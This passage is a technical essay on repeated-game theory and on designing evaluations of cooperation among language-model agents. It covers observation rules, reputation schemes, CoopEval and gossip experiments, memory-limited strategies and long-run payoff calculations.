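This gives Y a reason not to punish. Suppose that CoopEval's payoffs apply with δ = 0.8, and that everyone except X copies what their new partner did in its last game. If Y cooperates with X, it gets nothing this round and 2 points in every later round, which is worth 8 after discounting. If Y defects against X, it gets 1 point now, but Z will defect against it next round. Y's best response is to cooperate with Z anyway, which earns 0 but restores its record for later rounds, for a total of 7.4. Y does better by letting X exploit it, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes X.

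Second-order information solves this problem. If Z can see that Y defected against an agent that had defected against a cooperator, Z can cooperate with Y. Punishing X is then worth 1 + 8 = 9 points to Y, compared with 8 for cooperating.

The general rule is that an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against another agent in good standing. Applying this rule can require a long record, because Z has to know whether X deserved punishment, which depends on the standing of the agent X defected against, and so on back to the first round. A limited record, such as the three-link chain in Vallinder and Hughes's donation experiment, does not go back that far.

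Image scoring is the simpler, first-order alternative, in which agents judge a partner only by what it did. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, and donors know a recipient's record with probability q. Image scoring is stable against free riders if qb > c. This is because, when each agent is a donor once and a recipient once per round, image scorers with clean records get b − c, while a lone defector gets (1 − q)b from donors who don't know its record.

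CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma fits this description because cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the partner 2. This means q has to be above 0.5. If the game might also end before anyone can respond, the condition becomes δqb > c, and at δ = 0.8 the record has to be visible more than 62.5% of the time.

Even when the condition holds, image scoring is vulnerable to second-order free riders, who cooperate with everybody. While nobody defects, they earn b − c, the same as image scorers. If a proportion x of agents are image scorers and the rest always cooperate, a lone defector earns (1 − xq)b, which is more than b − c when x is below c/(qb). With b twice c and every record visible, an agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating if fewer than half of the agents are image scorers. The composition of the test group therefore matters too, because a self-interested agent may defect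 in a group of very forgiving models and cooperate in a stricter group under the same observation rule.

Cooperation can still be possible when all records are hidden. In a finite group whose members keep meeting, each agent can cooperate until somebody defects against it and then defect against everyone. A single defection then spreads through the group until it reaches the agent that started it, and this threat can be enough to deter agents from defecting. But *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) points out that this arrangement fails in a large population if even one agent defects regardless of what it sees, because the others have to assume that defection has already begun to spread.

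Cooperation can also persist under anonymity if one decision-maker directs many agents. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman et al., 2026) analyses AI providers that each advise many clients and observe all of their clients' games. It proves that the providers can sustain cooperation in the long run even though no client knows which model advised its opponent.

### How payoffs change what a record can support

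Heller and Mohlin studied a very large population in which agents meet at random and each sees a few actions drawn from its partner's entire history. They departed from earlier work mainly by assuming that a small fraction of agents follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs. Full cooperation is always possible in equilibrium without these agents, but whether it is possible with them depends on two features of the payoffs.

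The first, g, is the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and the second, l, is the extra payoff from defecting against a defector. Both are divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, g is (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and l is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. With CoopEval's payoffs, both are 1.

If g is larger than l, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives, no matter how many past actions agents see. A partner with a clean record will probably cooperate, and because g is larger, an agent gains most by defecting against a likely cooperator. Agents that respond to these incentives therefore treat partners with clean records worse than partners with bad ones. An agent that always defects then loses nothing through its bad record, and it does better than every agent that sometimes cooperates.

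If g is smaller than l, seeing two past actions is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates with a partner who shows no defections and defects against one who shows two or more. After a single defection, agents defect only some of the time, because never doing so would let an agent defect occasionally without being punished, and always doing so would make defections multiply as each one showed up in the samples of several later partners. With only one visible action, cooperation also requires g to be below 1.

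Heller and Mohlin considered other observation rules. The table applies their conditions to Axelrod's payoffs, CoopEval's payoffs and a version of CoopEval's in which the exploiter gets 2.5 points instead of 3.

| What agents see of a partner's past games | Condition for cooperation | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 2.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions (at least two) | g < l | No | Borderline | Yes |
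| Both players' actions (at least two games) | g < (l + 1)/2 | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Only whether both players cooperated (at least two games) | g < (l + 1)/2 | No | Borderline | Yes |
| The partner's actions, but only against cooperators | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Axelrod's payoffs and CoopEval's have the same threshold of 0.5 with a fixed partner, but they are not interchangeable when partners change. CoopEval's payoffs fall exactly on the boundary in three of the four rows. In the first row, cooperation is still an equilibrium at the boundary, but Heller and Mohlin note that only defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of agents who switch strategy together cannot displace it. Lowering one payoff by half a point removes the problem.

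The rule in the last row works in every prisoner's dilemma, which is surprising because it reveals less than full disclosure does. If the evaluator hides what a partner did to defectors, Z never sees that Y punished X, so Y can punish without damaging its reputation and Z doesn't have to judge whether the punishment was justified. An evaluator can implement this by filtering the history before writing it into the prompt.

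These results assume a huge population of extremely patient agents, so they are only a rough guide to a test with a dozen agents. The assumption that some agents follow fixed strategies is more realistic for language models. In CoopEval, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the one-off games, although the only Nash equilibrium in each was for every player to defect.

### Gossip as a public signal

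The gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows what happens when a rule that makes cooperation rational replaces one that makes it irrational. Agents alternated between donor and recipient and met a new partner each time. Under private monitoring, only the recipient learned what the donor had done. Since the two would never meet again, the donor gained nothing by helping, and defecting in every round was the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

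In the gossip version, the recipient then sent a message about the donor to the whole group. This is imperfect public monitoring, because the message may be false. If recipients report truthfully, donors can help only those with no reported defections. A donor who helps gives up c now and receives b in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. The discount factor γ plays the same role as δ. The threshold is the same when everyone can see every action. But universal defection is also still an equilibrium, so we cannot tell from the theory which one the agents will reach.

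The experiments used γ = 0.99 by default and repeated each condition with five random seeds. The table gives the share of rounds in which donors helped, in games that agents believed would continue indefinitely.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
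| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip, but with gossip all eight cooperated most of the time. The figures for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are uncertain, with standard errors between 0.16 and 0.24, but the overall change is far too large to be due to chance.

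Zhu and colleagues also varied the incentives directly. The models they class as reasoning models mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. Cooperation generally rose with γ, especially among the reasoning models. These results are good evidence that the reasoning models were responding to whether cooperation benefited them.

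However, donors also learned from the messages what others approved of, because recipients chose among five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 and did not explain which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even with an explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. An evaluator who wants to test whether agents can use a record of actions should therefore leave out the commentary and expect less cooperation.

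### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making cooperation rational across the same models and games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points. The prompts used neutral labels for the actions and did not name the games, which made it harder for models to recite a familiar answer.

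Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there were three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns 2 points more than it, and the other earns 2 points less than it.
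- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

In the repeated versions, agents saw the last three rounds (k = 3), and the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8). With a fixed partner, they saw both players' actions. With changing partners, the first-order version showed each agent's recent games, including the opponent's action in each round. The higher-order version added the earlier games of those opponents, and of their own opponents, within the same window. To reduce random variation, every match ran for 15 rounds, and each round was weighted by the chance that the game would have reached it.

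The main theorem covers any game in which some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium. If δ is high enough, players can sustain the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, either with a fixed partner or with changing partners and higher-order information. For changing partners, the proof uses the standing rule, so it requires an unlimited history.

For the rules in the experiment, the paper proves only a weaker result. With a finite window, or with first-order information alone, cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if the window is long enough and δ is high enough. Agents in the proof defect whenever the visible record contains anything except full cooperation, even if the defection was justified punishment. Agents might therefore not want to carry out the threat if they had to, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't require that they would. With a fixed partner, a stronger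 guarantee is possible, because GRIM is subgame perfect even with one visible round.

The finite-window proof compares the gain from one defection with the loss over the next k rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 point and then loses at least 1 point per round for three rounds. At δ = 0.8, the discounted loss is at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952 points, so cooperation is rational by a wide margin. Relative to the gain, the margin is much smaller in the trust game, where a player who keeps the returns gains 10 points and then loses 6 per round, or about 11.7 in total after discounting.

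Tewolde and colleagues rescaled average payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. The table gives their overall scores and scores for each game, the latter calculated from the average payoffs they report. It also lists the lowest δ at which GRIM can sustain cooperation with a fixed partner.

| Game | Lowest δ for GRIM | One-off game | Fixed partner | Changing partners, first-order | Changing partners, higher-order |
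|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.625 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| All four | | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 |

Cooperation was possible in equilibrium in every repeated version, yet the scores ranged from almost 0 to almost 0.9. The threshold doesn't help predict the scores. The traveller's dilemma has the lowest threshold, but the models did slightly worse with changing partners than in the one-off game.

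In the trust game, the two players together earn 20 points whenever the first player invests, whether or not the second shares the returns, and 8 points whenever the first does not. Their combined score therefore measures only how often the first player invested. An evaluator who wants to know whether the second player was trustworthy would have to look at its actions separately.

Changing partners caused difficulty partly because agents gained very little from a good record. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. But they punished partners that had just defected by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. They mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their explanations and reciprocity in none.

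The design may have added to this uncertainty. Agents submitted a probability for each action, and the program randomly chose the action that others would see using those probabilities. An agent that intended to cooperate 90% of the time would appear to defect in about one round in ten, and its next partner could not tell this from a deliberate betrayal.

Tewolde and colleagues then varied k and δ in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, each cooperative choice adds 1 point to the pair's total, so average payoffs can be converted into cooperation rates. The second column gives the minimum future loss from one defection, calculated as above. The gain from defecting is always 1, so a larger loss means a stronger reason to cooperate.

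| Setting | Future loss from defecting | Fixed partner | Changing partners, first-order | Changing partners, higher-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, δ = 0.8 | 1.44 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| k = 3, δ = 0.7 | 1.53 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| k = 3, δ = 0.8 | 1.95 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| k = 4, δ = 0.8 | 2.36 | 85% | 42% | 41% |
| k = 3, δ = 0.9 | 2.44 | 84% | 32% | 41% |

With a fixed partner, neither setting made much difference. With changing partners, cooperation was highest in the two settings where the theory gives the weakest reason for it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, which might explain the effect of k. They offer no comparable explanation for the effect of δ. The result is also the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found with gossip.

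These comparisons are noisy, because Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times. With higher-order information and δ = 0.8, the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.89 points at k = 2, 1.09 at k = 3 and 1.80 at k = 4. It is unlikely that a third visible round destroyed cooperation and a fourth restored it. The ablations also weaken the case that higher-order information is harmful, because it was associated with less cooperation in three of the five settings and with more in the other two.

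The models could sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones, and with a fixed partner the average score rose from 0.587 to 0.992. An agent's behaviour under a given rule also depends on whom it expects to meet, and an equilibrium calculation assumes that everyone's expectations are correct.

### People under three kinds of monitoring

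Human behaviour can differ from the theory in the opposite direction. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner and a 10% chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9. Under perfect monitoring, players saw each other's actions. Under public monitoring, both players instead saw a signal of each player's action, and each signal was wrong 10% of the time. Private monitoring used the same error rate, but each player saw only the signal about the other's action. Expected payoffs were the same in all three versions.

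Private monitoring should make cooperation much harder. Suppose you expect your partner to cooperate but receive a signal that it defected. The signal is probably an error, and your partner doesn't know that you received it. If you retaliate, your partner will probably see a defection and retaliate too, so you do better to ignore the signal. But if both players ignore bad signals, either can defect without consequences. Equilibria with cooperation therefore require players to randomise in a carefully balanced way, and people in a laboratory seem unlikely to work this out.

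Players under private monitoring still cooperated at rates similar to those under perfect and public monitoring, but their strategies differed. The most common cooperative strategies under perfect monitoring punished the first defection, while those under public and private monitoring did not punish a single bad signal. After punishing, players returned to cooperation more slowly under private monitoring than under public monitoring. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that these changes in strategy reduced the damage done by the noise.

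People also sometimes cooperate less than the theory allows. Aoyagi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which players changed partners at random within small groups and had no information about each other's past. The threat that defection would spread could sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but cooperation broke down in all but very small groups.

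## Reducing the strategies to a set that can be tested

An observation rule that makes cooperation rational may still leave far too many strategies to test. The number of strategies depends on how many situations an agent can face, where a situation is any information the prompt might contain before the agent acts. There is one situation before the first round, and the number quadruples with each later round, so a ten-round game in which the agent sees the full history has 1 + 4 + 16 + ... + 4^9 = (4^10 − 1)/3 = 349,525 situations.

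A deterministic strategy assigns one of two actions to each situation, so there are 2^349,525 possible strategies, a number with more than 105,000 digits. A randomising agent instead has a probability of cooperating in each situation, and an evaluator would have to estimate every one. The table shows how much a narrower view reduces the work. The last column assumes 50 calls per situation, as in the tests by Pal and colleagues.

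| What the agent sees | Situations | Deterministic strategies | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's last action | 3 | 8 | 150 |
| Both players' last actions | 5 | 32 | 250 |
| Partner's last two actions | 7 | 128 | 350 |
| Partner's last three actions | 15 | 32,768 | 750 |
| Both players' last two actions | 21 | 2,097,152 | 1,050 |
| Both players' last three actions | 85 | about 3.9 × 10^25 | 4,250 |
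| Everything, in a ten-round game | 349,525 | 2^349,525 | about 17.5 million |

These counts include the opening rounds, when the history is shorter than the memory window. Theorists often leave these rounds out because they rarely matter in an endless game, and so count 4 situations for one round of memory and 16 for two. An evaluation has a limited number of rounds, so its counts should include the opening ones.

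If the set is small enough, an evaluator can play every strategy against every other. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kretz, 2018) does this for several of the sets in the table. The eight strategies that use only the partner's last action make 36 pairings, counting each strategy against itself, and the 32 in the next row make 528. Strategies that use both players' actions from the last two rounds would make about 2.2 trillion pairings.

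Even when a complete set of strategies is tested, their ranking can depend on the payoffs and on whether strategies also play against themselves. Kretz repeatedly eliminated every strategy that scored below average. Among the eight simplest strategies, tit-for-tat won with the payoffs that CoopEval uses, and always-defect won with Axelrod's. When strategies did not also play against themselves, always-defect won with both sets of payoffs.

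Other information in the prompt can raise the counts. In a ten-round test, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tells agents the current round and the total number of rounds. If an evaluator added this to a prompt that otherwise showed only the previous round, the number of situations would rise from 5 to 37, because the agent could respond differently to each of the four outcomes in each of the nine rounds after the first. Letting an agent sometimes see its partner's current move has a similar effect. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* describes how such a player responds to the previous round with twelve probabilities instead of four.

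### Shorter memory

Showing an agent both players' last n actions, and nothing else about the past, limits it to memory-n strategies. Even n = 1 allows most of the famous ones, including tit-for-tat, GRIM, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver, but not tit-for-two-tats, which depends on the partner's last two actions.

Limiting the set to memory-1 strategies also rules out strategies that depend on the round number. When GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, it responded to mutual cooperation in two different ways, which no memory-1 strategy can do with certainty.

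GRIM plays the same way with one visible round as with full history only as long as nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a GRIM player is punishing its partner and accidentally cooperates in a round when the partner also cooperates. With full history, it would go back to defecting because it could still see the partner's original defection. With one visible round, it sees only mutual cooperation and resumes cooperating.

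If players make no mistakes, the 32 deterministic memory-1 strategies produce only 26 distinct ways of playing. A player that opens with cooperation and cooperates after both CC and CD never defects, so its rules for DC and DD are never used. Four of the 32 strategies therefore always cooperate, and another four always defect.

Strategies with more memory can be subtler, but they are hard to find. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* used a supercomputer to search the deterministic memory-3 strategies for "friendly rivals", which cooperate with copies of themselves and never let an opponent outscore them. Only a tiny fraction qualified.

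### Reactive and counting strategies

An evaluator can reduce the set further by hiding the agent's own past actions. This leaves only reactive strategies, such as tit-for-tat and its generous version. GRIM, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver are no longer possible, because their response to at least one of the partner's actions depends on the player's own past action. Tit-for-two-tats becomes possible again if the prompt shows the partner's last two actions, which takes 7 situations. Showing both players' last two actions would take 21.

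A still smaller set contains strategies that depend on how often the partner cooperated in the last n rounds, but not on when. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) calls these counting strategies. An evaluator can restrict an agent to them by replacing the list of actions with a summary such as "your partner cooperated in two of the last three rounds". With a window of two or more rounds, this rules out even tit-for-tat, because the agent can't tell from such a summary whether the partner cooperated in the latest round.

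A counting strategy can still sustain cooperation. As before, c is what a cooperator gives up and b is what its partner gains; in CoopEval, c is 1 and b is 2. Glynatsi and colleagues find that an agent can keep its partner cooperating in an endless game if it always cooperates when its partner has cooperated in all of the last n rounds, and lowers its cooperation probability by at least c/(nb) for each defection in those rounds. With CoopEval's three-round window, the agent could cooperate up to 83% of the time after one defection, 67% after two and 50% after three. No strategy, even one with a longer memory, would then earn its partner more than steady cooperation.

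### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the partner's response determines which state comes next. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) traces the practice of modeling players as automata to Neyman, who used it in 1985 to represent players with limited computing ability, and Rubinstein, who in 1986 made players' payoffs depend on how many states their automata used.

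Tit-for-tat, GRIM, Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift can each be written as a two-state machine. The win-stay lose-shift machine, for example, keeps its state when the partner cooperates and switches when the partner defects. Two-state machines can play in the same 26 ways as memory-1 strategies, because a machine's last action identifies the state it was in.

An automaton with three states can follow some strategies that no agent with a fixed history window can. For example, it can forgive its partner's first defection but permanently punish a second, however much later it comes. It uses one state for a clean record, one for a single defection and one for permanent punishment. A memory-n agent can't do this for any n, because the first defection eventually leaves the window. But limiting the number of states also rules out some strategies. In an endless game, no finite automaton can follow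 the rule "defect if my partner has defected in more than half of all rounds", because the running count can grow without limit.

A language model that starts afresh with every call can't carry an internal state from one call to the next unless the prompt provides it. An evaluator could let the agent choose a label (A, B or C) at the end of each round, then show it only that label and the partner's last action. This gives seven situations, including the opening, but the evaluator has to record both the agent's action and its next label in each.

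Halpern and Pass also show that deducting points for computation can explain why people cooperate in games with a known last round. A player who wants to defect only in the last round has to keep track of the round number. With Axelrod's payoffs, that defection gains 2 points, so it isn't worthwhile if the deduction for keeping count is larger.

### A menu of named strategies

An evaluator can record agents' play and find the closest match on a list of known strategies, instead of limiting what the agents see. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) points to a library of 240 strategies. Including strategies with very long memories on the list takes little extra effort, and many of the named strategies listed in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* have no memory limit.

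The drawback is that matching always produces a label, even if none of the candidate strategies fits. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared language models' play with always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Matches to the two unconditional strategies were often exact, but nearly all the tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift labels marked only the closest of the four strategies. In most models, play also moved further from all four as the payoffs grew.

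Short games make poor fits look better than they are. Suppose an agent tosses a coin in each of ten rounds to decide whether to cooperate or defect. The better match out of "always cooperate" and "always defect" will agree with its moves in 6.2 rounds on average, and adding more strategies to the set raises that number. An evaluator should therefore report how many rounds the best match got wrong, and compare that with the result for an agent that chooses by coin toss.

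Menus are more dependable as a source of opponents. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used ten classic strategies alongside its language models. With fixed opponents, every model faces the same rules of play, so differences between models can't come from opponents adapting to them. The results still apply only to those opponents. For example, testing tit-for-two-tats against a menu with no player that defects every second round would never show that it leaves those defections unpunished.

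### A threshold on a single signal

The most drastic reduction replaces the history with one number. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2022) studies agents that play a single round and see only how different their partner's policy is from their own. An agent cooperates if the difference is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise, so its whole strategy is that threshold. It can't reciprocate, because it knows nothing about what its partner has done.

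Earlier research had shown that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a much weaker signal would be enough. In their main example, both players earn G points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player that defects against a cooperator earns G + 1, and the cooperator earns 0. With G = 2, these are CoopEval's payoffs. Each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

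If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by a small amount x, the gap becomes x and its partner cooperates with probability 1 − x. The player itself cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because it sees the same gap and also applies a stricter test. It saves 2x points by cooperating less and loses Gx because its partner does too. The player therefore gains nothing from the change when G is at least 2, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. At exactly 2 the player breaks even, so the equilibrium is fragile.

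Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same holds for any pair of equal thresholds above 0 and up to 1. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, the players always defect, which is also an equilibrium. A more general theorem covers other games and other measures of difference. With a suitable measure, even one whose signal has only two values, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

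Learning to cooperate this way is much harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation earned each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. If one network ignores similarity, its partner gains nothing by being similar, so neither network benefits from starting to use the signal.

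Prior training helped a great deal. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this training but less once they began adjusting to each other. An evaluator who trains agents should therefore not take mutual defection as proof that the observation rule made cooperation impossible.

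A threshold also doesn't describe every language model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a similarity score before a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and three of those switched sharply. A recent GPT model defected at every score. The Claude model's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80% and then fell to zero, so an evaluator who tested only the two extremes would have concluded that it always defects. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities.

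### Calculating long-run payoffs

When both players use memory-1 strategies, an evaluator can calculate their long-run payoffs without simulating any games. The probabilities for the next round depend only on the outcome of the last one, so the game is a Markov chain with four states (CC, CD, DC and DD).

The players are X and Y, and each outcome lists X's action first. If the last outcome was CD, Y exploited X, and X now cooperates with the probability its strategy gives for CD. With Y's action listed first, the same outcome is DC, so Y cooperates with the probability its own strategy gives for DC. The players choose independently, so the probability of CC in the next round is the product of these two probabilities.

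| Last outcome | X uses its probability for | Y uses its probability for |
|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | CC |
| CD | CD | DC |
| DC | DC | CD |
| DD | DD | DD |

Doing this for every outcome gives a table of 16 transition probabilities. The long-run shares of rounds spent in each state are the four numbers that stay the same after another round of play. X's average payoff is 3 times the share of CC, plus 5 times the share of DC, plus the share of DD.

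Always defect exploits Forgiver, which Claude Sonnet 4 played in the one-round test. Forgiver cooperates in the first round, defects in the second, and cooperates again after that mutual defection, so the game alternates between CD and DD indefinitely. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation. Forgiver averages half a point.

Forgiver is a Nash equilibrium of the endless game because no other strategy does better against it than Forgiver itself. Each time Forgiver is about to cooperate, its partner can cooperate for 3 points, or defect for 5 and then get at most 1 in the next round, after which Forgiver is ready to cooperate again. Defecting therefore averages at most 3 points per round, which can match cooperating but not beat it.

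With a continuation probability δ, the defector's advantage in the first round gives it a higher expected score than steady cooperation would. The defector earns an expected total of (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) points. Dividing by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), gives (5 + δ)/(1 + δ) per round, which is above the 3 points from steady cooperation for every δ below 1. At δ = 0.99 it is 3.01, or about 301 points over an expected 100 rounds, compared with 300 for steady cooperation. The extra point comes from games that end after an odd number of rounds, when the defector has collected one more 5 than 1. Forgiver therefore stops being an equilibrium as soon as the game has any chance of ending, though the margin is small when δ is close to 1.

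Forgiver is an equilibrium only when δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P), where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. This threshold is 1 with both Axelrod's and CoopEval's payoffs. If an evaluator lowered Axelrod's T from 5 to 4.5, Forgiver would be an equilibrium for any δ of at least 0.75. A small change in the payoffs can thus change whether an agent's strategy counts as an equilibrium, even if the agent behaves as before.

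The same method works when players randomise. Suppose a variant of Forgiver cooperates 10% of the time right after being exploited, and let x be the share of rounds in which always defect exploits it. Exploitation follows one tenth of those rounds and every round of mutual defection. This gives x = 0.1x + (1 − x), or x = 0.526. The defector now averages 3.11 points, so the variant is not an equilibrium even in the endless game.

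The opening moves can matter too. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if both open with cooperation, defect forever if both open with defection, and take turns exploiting each other if they open differently. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) shows that openings have no effect on long-run payoffs if one player's four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, unless the other player always repeats its own last action.

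### Memory-1 players against longer memories

Checking every possible response is easy for Forgiver but harder for most strategies. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves that a longer memory does not help a partner exploit an agent that sees one round. If X follows a fixed memory-1 strategy in an endlessly repeated game, Y can replace any longer-memory strategy with a memory-1 strategy that gives both players the same long-run average payoffs.

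After a given outcome, such as CD, this substitute cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of the time that Y cooperates after that outcome. Y's choices may depend on older events, but X can't respond to them. To X, Y's longer memory is no different from a source of random numbers, so replacing it with a probability leaves the payoffs unchanged.

For example, let Y play tit-for-two-tats against an X that tosses a coin every round. Y cooperates whenever X has just cooperated. If X has just defected, Y's response depends on what X did two rounds ago. The substitute can't see that round, but it can use Y's last action to estimate what X did. If Y defected last round, X must have defected two rounds ago, so the substitute defects. If Y cooperated last round, there is a two-thirds chance that X cooperated two rounds ago, so the substitute cooperates with probability two-thirds. On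 average, both versions of Y cooperate in 75% of rounds, and the payoffs are the same.

This makes it much easier to check whether a measured memory-1 strategy is an equilibrium of the endless game, because the evaluator only has to compare it with other memory-1 strategies. Wang and Lin reduce the work further by showing that if the measured strategy's four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, at least one best response is deterministic, and only 11 deterministic candidates can lead to different payoffs.

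Reactive strategies, in which an agent sees only its partner's last n actions, are even easier to test. Glynatsi and colleagues show that the partner always has a best response that depends only on its own last n actions. For n = 1, the evaluator only has to try a partner that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that alternates between the two.

It is easy to overlook a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Suppose an agent plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives a defection with probability f. With Axelrod's payoffs, always defect averages 1 + 4f per round against this agent, which exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 only when f is above 1/2. An alternating partner averages 2.5 + 1.5f, which exceeds 3 when f is above 1/3. An evaluator who tested only always defect would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent could safely forgive 40% of defections.

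A partner can find such weaknesses only if it sees its own past actions. At f = 0.4, the alternating partner earns 3.1 points per round, while a partner that sees only the agent's last action can earn at most about 3.02. Glynatsi and colleagues found a similar gap when they played random opponents against an agent that saw two of its partner's actions. Opponents that remembered only their own last two actions could reach every combination of payoffs available to opponents that saw both players' actions, but opponents that saw only the agent's actions could not.

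### Where the result stops applying

Press and Dyson's result holds for one opponent at a time, and the substitute strategy may be different for each. For example, no single memory-1 strategy can replace tit-for-two-tats against both a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting and a partner that chooses by coin toss. Tit-for-two-tats always cooperates with the alternating partner, because it never sees two defections in a row. A memory-1 substitute would have to cooperate after both CC and CD to match this. But once it had cooperated, it would never defect against the coin-tosser, while tit-for-two-tats does so a quarter of the time.

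Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, tested how much this matters. In each of 152 trials, they drew two random memory-1 opponents and searched for the memory-1 strategy with the best average score against the pair. They then searched for the best strategy that could also use the opponent's first two moves. This longer-memory strategy never did worse than the best memory-1 strategy and often did better, probably because the opening moves helped it distinguish the two opponents.

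An evaluator can remove much of this disadvantage by labelling the opponents. An agent that knows which of two fixed opponents it faces can use a separate memory-1 strategy for each, and Press and Dyson's result then applies to each pairing. If opponents are anonymous, a one-round window may lower an agent's score because the agent can't tell them apart. Wang and Lin add that the best memory-1 strategy against several opponents may have to randomise, so checking only deterministic candidates is no longer enough.

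Success against one opponent may also be a poor guide to success in a group. Press and Dyson used their result to show that a memory-1 player can extort its partner. One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner and 0 after mutual defection. In the long run, its average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does. The partner maximises its own score by always cooperating, which gives it 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. Remembering more rounds can't raise the partner's score above this.

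Extortion does badly when many strategies meet. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) describes a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin that included a milder extortionate strategy. It won more matches than any strategy except always defect, but came second to last in total points. By contrast, tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but earns a lot from long runs of mutual cooperation.

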